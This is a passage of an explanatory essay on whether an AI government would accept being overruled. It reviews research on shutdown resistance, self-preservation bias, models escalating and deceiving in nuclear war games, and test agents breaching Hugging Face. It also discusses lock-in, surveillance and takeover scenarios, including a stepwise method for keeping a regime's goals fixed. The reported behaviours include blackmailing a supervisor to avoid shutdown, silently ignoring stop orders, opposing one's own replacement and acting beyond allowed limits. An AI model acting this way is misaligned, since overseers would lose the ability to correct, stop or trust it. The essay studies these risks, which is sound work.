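Selection also counts against the AI, as Davidson acknowledges. If an AI has seized power against its developers' wishes, they have certainly failed to teach it to accept correction, so they may have failed to teach it kindness as well. Its goals might then be so alien that the future it created would contain nothing people would value. Even a vicious dictator usually wants some things that other people want. He breathes the same air, so he has a reason not to poison it, and he may have children he wants to be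 happy.

A human dictator is also easier to influence than an AI. People can flatter, frighten or persuade him, and he may soften with age. He can die without having arranged for an AI to continue his rule. While he lives, at least one person can still stop any AI he uses. This is a very poor form of human override, but it might matter if the AI began doing something that even he found horrifying. However, he can also tell the AI to do something it would otherwise have refused.

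How the ruler came to power matters a lot to this comparison, more than Davidson's framing suggests. Both of his candidates have seized the world, which is a bad sign about their character. But legislators might appoint an AI government after long testing and a public vote, and its position would then be no evidence that it had deceived anyone. A human dictator could likewise inherit power without having fought for it. The well-tested AI would probably be a better bet than a person who had just staged a coup, while an AI that had escaped its developers would probably be a worse bet than a mild hereditary prince. If either ruler turned out badly, the soldiers, clerks and taxpayers who once limited the damage could no longer do so.

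## Would AI systems accept being overruled, and how do they use force in tests?

If an AI government did not need soldiers and clerks who might disobey it, people who wanted to remove it would depend largely on its willingness to stop when told. Most current AI models nearly always stop if the order is clear and they can verify the sender, but some are much less reliable when they can't verify the sender. In simulated nuclear crises, models have often used nuclear weapons. None of the systems in these experiments commanded a real police force or army, so the results are only indirect evidence of how an AI government would behave.

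### Why would a system resist?

In papers from 2008 and 2012, Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that AI agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, even without a fear of death, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. A system that has to collect taxes, run the railways or cure malaria cannot do so after somebody switches it off.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting a few innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with their own off-switch, even when this is costly. A simplified version shows why. Suppose there is a probability *g* that somebody switches the system off if it does nothing, and the system can lower this to *f* by interfering. If it expects to achieve *U* by staying on and *P* if people switch it off, interfering gains it

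(*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*).

This is positive whenever *U* is larger than *P*. If a treasury system expects to collect €10 billion more by staying on, and hiding a mistake would cut the chance of a shutdown from 30% to 10%, then hiding it is worth €2 billion to the system. If it expected its replacement to collect more, it would have a reason to get itself switched off.

One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the shutdown switch. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this agent with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working while nobody objects and to stop once someone tells it to.

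Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several goals, and that respect for what people want could outweigh the usefulness of avoiding shutdown. He thinks it takes strong extra assumptions to show that an agent would still resist shutdown when its own actions were leading to a global catastrophe, since a catastrophe would harm many of the goals it might have. This is a fair objection to arguments about human extinction, but it is less reassuring about government, where a treasury system could resist replacement over a disagreement about tax rates that threatened no catastrophe.

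Training can make a model either more or less willing to accept shutdown. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on short answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving, for instance because a replacement would lose unfinished work. Researchers then tested the models in longer conversations about new situations. In one conversation, the model argued clearly for its own survival, and a judge gave it 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though it neither refused an order nor deceived anyone. A government system trained on decades of memos in which departments defend their budgets might pick up a similar habit without anyone intending it.

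### How strong is the evidence?

Uuk and colleagues, who rated loss of control "weakly plausible" in their review, looked for evidence of eight properties that could help a system escape human control, including self-preservation, strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to other computers. Three of the reviewers scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure and covered the whole property, and whether the result was likely to hold outside the laboratory. They classed a study as "speculative" if it had any failing score, as weak evidence for or against the property if its scores were mostly cautious, and as strong evidence if they were mostly good.

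The reviewers rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible, including self-preservation. The evidence on self-copying was speculative because the two available studies disagreed. On balance, the studies were weak evidence against situational awareness, a model's ability to understand and use facts about its own circumstances. No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The evidence was weak even though the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

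Only two of the studies concerned self-preservation. In the better-known one, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models in 2025. In one scenario, a model read company emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models still blackmailed him when the experimenters gave them no particular goal and said their replacement would have the same priorities.

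Uuk and colleagues object that the scenario made harmful behaviour the only way for the model to protect its goals, so the experiment may have measured problem-solving. Some models also generated arguments that the company needed them, which is not quite the same as seeking to survive. The reason for the behaviour would matter little to someone in the supervisor's position, but it matters for prediction. A model that solves whatever problem it is given may behave quite differently in an office where the inbox contains no secret it could use.

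### Resistance or confusion?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent resistance to shutdown in one test disappeared when the instructions were made clearer. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they gave the model a series of easy maths problems and told it to keep requesting the next one until it had finished. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut it down. To obey the shutdown, it had to make that request and abandon the remaining problems.

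| What the instructions said about shutdown | Gemini requested the next problem at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and the model should keep making requests | 100% |
| The same, but the experimenters will also wipe the model and replace it | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The test was strict, since a model failed if it looked at its files before complying. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the two clearest sets of instructions. All three models always obeyed when the shutdown order came after the maths was finished. Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle.

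Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the experiment offers little evidence about any survival drive and more about accidents caused by unclear instructions. Some commenters on their post were not reassured. One argued that a model without a lasting survival drive is about as dangerous if it works out afresh, in each new task, that being stopped would get in the way. Clear instructions can correct one case at a time, but nobody can list every case in advance. Another commenter replied that the problem becomes much more manageable if models reliably obey a plain sentence ranking shutdown above everything else.

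The defenders have the stronger argument about the maths test. But governments give their officials conflicting instructions all the time. A police force has to keep order, protect demonstrators, obey the courts and stay within its budget, and much of politics is arguing about which comes first. An AI that treats an unclear order to stop as another obstacle would be dangerous in a job like that, even if it had no wish to survive.

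### Stop orders during ordinary work

Researchers have put newer models through less theatrical tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted an order to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming work and tracked what a model did next, in 63,000 tests across seven models. The stated reason for the order might be an emergency halt by a human overseer, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from its authorised operator.

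With this check available, models failed to stop, on average, in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recordings of real developers at work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7%.

Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a stop order in the data the model was reading. When the order is hidden in the data, the model should keep working, because anyone could have planted it. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the task set on which models failed to stop most often.

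| Model | Ignored an order it could check | Ignored an order it could not check | Obeyed a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

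An AI government that stopped whenever a document told it to would be easy to sabotage. Gemini has this weakness, although it looks very obedient in the first two columns. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the orders it could not check but obeyed the ones it could. That is roughly how a sensible official would treat an unsigned letter ordering her to close her department, so a low rate of obedience is not always a bad sign. A state would still have to decide who may hold the key for signing genuine orders.

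Doubt about the sender did not explain every refusal. In the recordings of real developers, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was valid. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because in nearly a fifth of all failures in these recordings the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, apparently by mistake. In other cases the model put the task first. When Kimi was told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the model kept working without saying it refused. People who supervise such a system would need to watch what it does, because it might not tell them that it had declined to stop.

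These tests start when the order arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only whether models would resist so that they could finish an assigned task. A model with unwanted goals of its own might resist more.

### Advising on one's own replacement

An AI government could keep power without refusing any order if people relied on it for advice about whether to replace it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on this kind of decision. Each model received the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and a slightly better candidate to replace it. The model recommended whether to make the replacement, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the candidate. A model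 that judged only by the scores would give the same recommendation both times.

Most models often opposed being replaced in role-play tests. Migliarini and colleagues measured how often a model recommended keeping the existing system when it played that system, but recommended the replacement when it played the candidate. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. When playing the existing system, models tended to bring up switching costs and risks that were not in the scenario. When playing the candidate, they dismissed the same costs. The bias was strongest when the candidate was only slightly better, which is also when an adviser's opinion is most likely to decide the outcome.

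Some instructions lowered the rate, but none eliminated it. One version of Qwen had a rate of 76.6%, and asking it to be honest, helpful and harmless made no real difference. Telling it to accept replacement cut the rate to 32.1%. The same instruction cut the rate from 33.2% to 3.2% in a version that reasons at length before answering. Telling the reasoning version that it was being evaluated also cut its rate, to 19.7%, so some of its good behaviour may depend on being told that it is being tested.

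A model can show this pattern because of the role it is given, without any wish to survive. A debating student assigned to defend the old system would also find reasons to keep it, and would find reasons to replace it if she changed sides. When Migliarini and colleagues asked the models to judge two other systems as outside evaluators, their verdicts mostly matched the ones they gave as the candidate. The distortion therefore came mainly from the role of incumbent, which an AI government would hold permanently.

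The lowest rate is not necessarily the best result either. In another test, with real products and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores. People might prefer a ruler that accepts a worse replacement to one that refuses a better one, but it would still give them bad advice.

### Nuclear crises

The most detailed recent test of how models use force is a set of war games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played every other model six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose their real action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice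 with a more violent one to represent an accident.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the last column represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only through the accident rule, although it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

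In 329 turns of play, no model chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Models that were losing sometimes became less violent.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. Its opponents had learned from its earlier restraint that they could safely put pressure on it. A calm trial period is therefore poor grounds for appointing an AI government, because the calm might not last into a crisis with a deadline.

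Claude was deceptive in a more regular way. When little was at stake, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the conflict reached the nuclear level, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

The games do not show that these models would launch real missiles. The models played leaders of Cold War-style powers, one of them with a taste for risk, in a contest that somebody had to win. Human players also take risks in games that they would not take in office. However, Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models and national security experts responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the experimenters framed the scenario.

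A government uses force mostly against its own people, and there is much less evidence about how AI systems would do this. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) describes GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of language models manage a shared resource that they can exhaust by taking too much. The larger commercial models kept their communities going more often. This is relevant to whether AI systems can restrain themselves for a common good, but the models in GovSim were sharing a resource, not ruling with a police force. A closer test would put a model in charge of riot police facing a crowd that refuses to go home.

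### Agents on real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test scored them.

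The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it four days before OpenAI found, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents, but it learned of their probable role only a week after the attack ended. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April.

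In these cases the agents failed to stay within limits, which is different from refusing to stop. The cases are still more worrying than the laboratory results in one respect, because nobody had written a scenario to tempt the agents into attacking a real company. The number of agents involved also gives some support to the view that an AI government's many copies could act together, even if its designers meant to keep them apart.

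### From a test to a government

Critics of these experiments often object that models can tell they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues partly addressed this by asking two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The tests built from real developers' sessions scored 0.79 on average, about the same as ordinary transcripts of real use, which scored 0.81. So researchers can disguise a stop order in the middle of a programming job fairly well, but it would be much harder to convince a capable system in a test that it commanded a real army.

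These failure rates are also difficult to translate into the risk a government would face. Suppose a thousand tax offices each ran a system that ignored one stop order in a thousand. If the failures were independent, one system on average would ignore an order sent to every office, and the government could send someone to unplug it. But the offices would probably run copies of the same software and receive the same order for the same reason, so whatever led one copy to ignore it might lead all of them to. The average number of failures would be the same, but they would happen all at once, and the government might not have anyone available to unplug the systems.

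Companies can also retrain or withdraw present models, so the models' obedience is weak evidence of how they would behave in power. Uuk and colleagues suspect that for the most dangerous properties, researchers may never get evidence that carries over well to the real world, because a realistic enough experiment would be irresponsible. A country could reduce the risk by giving an AI control of one ministry at a time, but this would only show how the system behaves while people can still take the ministries back.

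## What could be lost, and could it be recovered?

How much harm an AI government could do depends partly on what people could still do about it. A woman who loses her house to a mistaken tax bill may get it back through a court. If the courts have lost their power, voters may be able to elect a government that restores it. If voters can't change the government either, they need a revolt or help from abroad. The table lists the possible losses from least to most serious, because each one tends to remove the usual way of recovering from the one before.

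| What people lose | What it would take | How they might recover |
|---|---|---|
| Money, homes or permits, through uncorrected mistakes | One system decides millions of cases | Appeals, refunds and a corrected system |
| Legal remedy and secure personal liberty | The system commands the police and can ignore the courts | A new government that obeys the courts |
| Collective self-government | No election or parliament can change what the system does | Mass refusal, revolt or foreign help |
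| Any realistic chance of removing the regime | The system needs no human helpers, keeps its goals and can suppress a revolt | A fault in the system or defeat from outside |
| The independence of other countries | The system becomes far stronger than foreign states | Rivals that act before it is too late |
| Human survival, or human freedom for good | The system dominates the world and its goals conflict with people's | Probably none |

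An AI government without human override would, almost by definition, meet the conditions for the losses down to self-government, even if it chose to treat people well. The losses below that depend on further assumptions about the system's abilities and goals, and they become more speculative towards the bottom.

### The same mistake every time

In a hypothetical country, the same million disabled people apply for a benefit each year, and all of them are entitled to it. Its 10,000 clerks each decide 100 claims a year and wrongly refuse 1% of them at random. A second country with the same number of applicants uses one AI model, which also wrongly refuses 1%, but always the same people, perhaps because it misreads the records of one hospital. Each country makes 10,000 mistakes a year, or 100,000 in ten years. The clerks' mistakes are spread over about 96,000 people, nearly all of whom lose one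 year's benefit, while the model's fall on 10,000 people, who lose the benefit for all ten years.

Appeals also work differently. If the 10,000 people refused in the first country go to a different clerk, about 9,900 will get their money, and a third clerk will leave only about one person without it. If a copy of the model hears the appeals in the second country, it will refuse all 10,000 again. Clerks also disagree, so an auditor who finds two identical claims with different results knows that one decision is wrong. The model gives identical claims the same wrong answer, so an auditor can't find its errors this way.

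Real clerks are less independent than this, because they follow the same manual and may share the same prejudices. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring the problem by dividing the number of people who fail under every decision-maker by the number expected if failures were independent. The ratio is 1 for two independent clerks and 100 for two copies of the benefits model.

Using several different models in an AI government would probably help less than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different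 companies had built them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

Copies of one model add even less. If the errors of *N* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4. When ten such agents traded in a prediction market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent working alone. The agents were unanimously wrong much more often than independent forecasters would have been, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

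Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that these measurements depend on what one counts as independence. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because the question would mislead almost anyone, and human experts might choose it too. Even without settling what counts as independence, the benefits office can tell that a second model is a weak check from how often it repeats the first model's mistakes.

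*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the best defence of using a single system. Critics worry that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it rejects will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten will be jobless whatever the employers use. The runner-up at one firm can still be the first choice at the next, since the first firm has already hired its top candidate. They also point out that bias in one algorithm is easier to find and correct than bias spread across many.

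The reply works less well for governments. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it fails if everyone above a fixed score gets the job, because using several algorithms then gives people more chances to pass. Most state decisions are like this. The number of people who may receive a disability benefit is not fixed, and one person's acquittal does not send somebody else to prison. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% would have had no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, the figure was about 20%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, since every firm was filling the same job, but a wrongly rejected applicant would also have had trouble finding a firm that disagreed.

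An ordinary government should take the point about finding bias seriously. An engineer can correct one model overnight, while retraining 10,000 clerks takes years. But somebody has to be able to order the correction, and under an AI government the order would have to come from the system that made the mistake. Even under a human government, Robodebt's averaging error was easy to find, and people found it years before the government gave way.

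### When voters cannot remove the government

A government that admits a mistake can repay benefits it wrongly withheld, but it can't give back years someone spent in prison. When a loss is permanent, how quickly people can stop a bad policy matters more than whether victims get compensation.

Elections are a crude way to stop a bad government, but Goldstein and Salib stress that voters don't need to know which policy would be best. They only need to notice that things are going badly and vote for someone else. The losers accept the result because they expect to have another chance, so a country can replace its rulers without bloodshed. Goldstein and Salib think this ability will become more valuable in the far future, when it will be less clear which policies work and bad ones could last longer.

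An AI government could run surveys and take complaints, and it might respond to them faster than a parliament. But it would also decide which complaints counted. If it had wrongly concluded that people from a hospital were committing fraud, it might treat their complaints as further evidence.

An AI government could also promise to hold elections later, but people would have little reason to rely on the promise. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by Acemoglu and Robinson in which a rich elite faces a revolt. The elite offers to tax itself and share the money, but the poor expect it to withdraw the offer once the danger has passed, so they revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because the elite cannot easily take it back. An AI government that offered elections in ten years would be in the elite's position. If people could revolt today but not in ten years, they would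 be least able to enforce the promise when it fell due.

### How long could a bad government last?

If a regime has the same chance *p* of ending each year, it lasts 1/*p* years on average. The chances in the table are illustrative, since nobody knows the true figure for an AI government.

| Chance of ending each year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% |
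| 1% | 100 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% |

An unlikely bad government can do more expected harm than a likelier one if it lasts much longer. Suppose a human dictator has a 50% chance of governing badly and an AI only a 5% chance. If bad dictatorships last 20 years on average and bad AI governments last 1,000, the expected duration of bad government is 10 years under the dictator and 50 under the AI. This calculation treats every bad year as equally bad and leaves out whatever a good AI government might achieve, but it shows that considering only how likely an AI is to govern badly can be misleading.

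The chance of an AI government ending would probably change over time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes rulers who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure the next 20, which they use to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime can therefore become permanent even if it lacked the means to do so when it took power.

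This effect could be powerful. If the chance of ending stays at 5% a year, the regime is certain to end eventually. If the chance starts at 5% and halves every ten years, the regime has about a 36% chance of never ending. This only holds if the halving continues. If the chance stopped falling at 1% a year, the regime would still end at some point, after another century on average.

### How could a regime keep its goals for centuries?

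Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. It does not claim that this is likely. It defines a feature of the future as locked in once the range of plausible outcomes has become much smaller, so people might still be able to change course in theory but would be very unlikely to do so.

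An AI government would not age and die as dictators do. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Coups, revolts and wars would still end most dictatorships.

The ability to copy a mind exactly could matter more. Written constitutions preserve their authors' words but can't answer questions about cases the authors never considered. An AI could store a detailed understanding of a constitution and apply it to new cases. MacAskill describes how a government might use this:

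1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It lets the AGI run the country, or builds all police and military machines to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. It stores copies in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them.
4. It regularly starts up the original version to check whether later versions still have the same goals.

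He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Stalin could have used a similar method to fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Storage errors would not be much of an obstacle. The system can keep three copies and, at each point, take the version that most of them share. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular point, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce the chance further.

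The regime would also have to stop rivals from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI to watch every person constantly. They estimate that in 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 per person per year. They also note that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the annual cost to roughly $300 to $15,000 per person. They think far less surveillance would be enough, since its main purpose would be to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

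MacAskill suggests that the regime might eventually need no surveillance. If it could choose the preferences of the next generation, which would be mostly AI systems but might include children, it could create subjects who would never want to rebel.

### What could break the lock?

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that an AI could store its goals accurately than that those goals would stay the same. A governing AI has to keep learning, and if its goals are mixed up with its other knowledge, as people's seem to be, learning may change them. Older versions of the AI could supervise newer ones and reset any whose goals had changed. At the extreme, the regime could forbid philosophy and halt technological progress so that it never met a situation its goals did not cover.

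The method that best preserves an AI's goals suits a regime with no serious rivals. A government of one country could hardly use it while its neighbours kept inventing things, so it would probably have to accept some drift in its goals. That drift might make it kinder or crueller, and its subjects would have no control over which.

The regime's uniformity could also bring it down. A majority vote among copies protects well against random hardware faults, but if ten copies share a flaw in their reasoning, all ten will make the same mistake. Finnveden and colleagues mention hacking as their main uncertainty about attacks on a dominant institution, since a very centralised system might be open to attacks that a divided one would survive. But a sudden failure would not necessarily restore human government. If the system had also been running the hospitals and the water supply, people might have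 to restore those services before they could hold elections.

Natural disasters seem less likely to end AI rule. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a well-prepared AI civilisation could use nuclear power to survive even a giant volcanic eruption that blocked the sun for years. Its human subjects might be less able to survive.

Goldstein and Salib make a more basic objection. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic dominance, and no institution has ever had that over the whole world. They think the important question is how such an institution could arise, and they see no obvious path from a liberal democracy, where elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent that kind of dominance. They also doubt that people with different values would agree to a permanent settlement when they could use ordinary contracts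 and laws. And the AI systems that are supposed to keep a ruler in power might have goals that conflict with his.

This is a strong objection to confident predictions of global lock-in, but a much weaker one within a single country, where a government with a monopoly of force is already dominant. Such governments have usually fallen because their own people deserted them or foreigners defeated them, and an AI government might not depend on people who could desert. Permanent rule could also come about without anyone agreeing to it, if legislators handed over power for the length of an emergency and then couldn't get it back.

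Claims about the longest timescales deserve particular caution. Holden Karnofsky used lock-in as part of a case that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* he described his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Still, the people living under a bad AI government would lose nearly as much if it lasted 200 years as if it lasted a million.

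### Would it stay within its borders?

Foreign states are the most obvious source of rescue for people who can't free themselves. In December 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia, and within two weeks it had driven the Khmer Rouge out of the capital. The invasion probably saved many lives, but well over a million people had already died. Vietnam acted largely because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking Vietnamese villages, and its troops stayed for about ten years. An AI government that abused its own people but avoided attacking its neighbors might give no other state a similar reason to invade.

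Nuclear weapons would make rescue even less likely. Since North Korea first tested one in 2006, its neighbours have had a strong reason not to remove its government by force. An AI government that took over a nuclear state would have the same protection. Foreign states could still deter it from attacking them, which would help contain it but do little for the people it governs.

Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by being better places to live. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Their loss of faith mattered because the regime needed them to believe in it. An AI government that needed no such believers might survive its subjects' envy of their neighbours for a very long time.

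Other countries might also adopt government by AI. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of Japan, which had almost completely suppressed guns while isolated but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. If an AI government could plan and fight faster than governments that wait for human approval, its neighbours might remove their own human vetoes in self-defence. Several countries could lose self-government this way without any of them conquering another.

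Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could also end up ruling the world. If the project can make its systems obey its governing board, and those systems rapidly develop into superintelligence, the board could gain a decisive advantage over every state. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a similar system. The board would then be what Bostrom calls a singleton, and it could choose whether to hand power back.

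Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement continues, how much the project needs from outsiders and who runs it. A company is the least likely to succeed, because its government starts out much stronger and can take it over. A government project would have no higher authority over it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless they got access to the model. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies. *AGI and World Government* describes itself as a work in progress and treats the scenario as a possibility worth preparing for.

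Such a world government would still have human override as long as the board could give orders. It would become an AI government if the board gave up that power, or if the systems had only appeared to obey. The difference might mean little to people in the rest of the world. One commenter on the essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* observed that if the project were American, more than 95% of humanity would have no say in what it did.

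The prospect of such a government is dangerous in itself. Countries that expected to lose their independence might steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. These reactions could cause a war even if the project would never have achieved the dominance those countries feared.

A singleton could prevent wars, enforce a ban on dangerous weapons and stop the competition that pushes states to hand more decisions to machines. Bostrom pointed out that it could be a democracy and could limit itself to enforcing a few rules. But if a singleton turned out badly, there would be nobody outside it to help.

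### Does superintelligence end liberal democracy by default?

In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, Michael Dickens argues that superintelligence, even if it reliably did what its controllers wanted, would produce a global dictatorship unless something unusual prevented it. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no one person can do too much damage. Suppose the head of a superintelligence programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, decides to seize power. The system could defeat the army if the president sent it, and the agency could refuse an order from Congress to hand over control. People would keep their rights only if whoever controlled the system let them.

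Dickens sees two ways out. AI might improve slowly, with many people controlling each generation and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. He thinks this is unlikely, because the best models need enormous computers and companies have strong reasons not to share their models. Or the system itself might protect liberal democracy and refuse orders to violate people's rights. It would then have to resist attempts to change it, so nobody could correct a mistake its designers had made about what liberal democracy requires. Even a perfect design might prevent people from ever adopting a better form of government.

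The second way out is a form of government without human override, though perhaps a limited one. A system that only blocked coups and otherwise left people to govern themselves would be much less dangerous than one that also ran the treasury. But it would still need enough force to defeat anyone who attempted a coup, and people would have to trust it to recognise one.

Commenters on the essay raised several objections. Dozens of companies and states are competing to build advanced AI, so several superintelligences may appear at about the same time. A government would probably notice what the agency was close to achieving and step in, and employees might leak or sabotage the plan. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish stable governments there. It was also the first country to have the atomic bomb, and it did not become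 a dictatorship.

The comparison with the bomb is weaker than it looks, because a bomb can't patrol a city, collect its taxes or find its dissidents, so a president with a nuclear monopoly still needed millions of people to govern. The trouble in Vietnam and Iraq also came partly from needing local people to cooperate. A superintelligence with enough robots might not need people to run its government or local people to cooperate. The objections about rivals, leaks and government intervention are better, because they apply before the system is that strong. The point, also made in the comments, that data centres will keep depending on their host country for energy and staff applies then too.

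Dickens seems right about what would happen if one group got far ahead of everybody else and no longer needed anyone's help. Calling this the strong default goes too far, since it is unclear whether either condition will hold. But a country could lose its democracy to much weaker AI, because a system would not have to defeat anybody if parliament voluntarily put it in charge of the police and the army and abolished the means of overruling it.

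### Extinction and permanent subjection

A regime doesn't have to kill its subjects to last. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution with unchallenged military dominance, and goals that did not rely on humans, could in principle replace the whole population with loyal AI systems, but they consider this wildly beyond what stability requires. Extinction would be likely only if the system could reach people everywhere, and if they either obstructed its goals or it sought their land and energy for other uses. A national AI government would usually lack that reach, although it might start a nuclear war or release an engineered disease.

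An AI would need worldwide control to rule people permanently, but it would not need to be hostile. It might keep people healthy and entertained while making sure they could never govern themselves. If it also shaped what later generations wanted, eventually nobody might want to recover what earlier people had lost. Caplan has suggested that permanent totalitarian rule might be worse than extinction, though whether it would be depends heavily on how the regime treats people.

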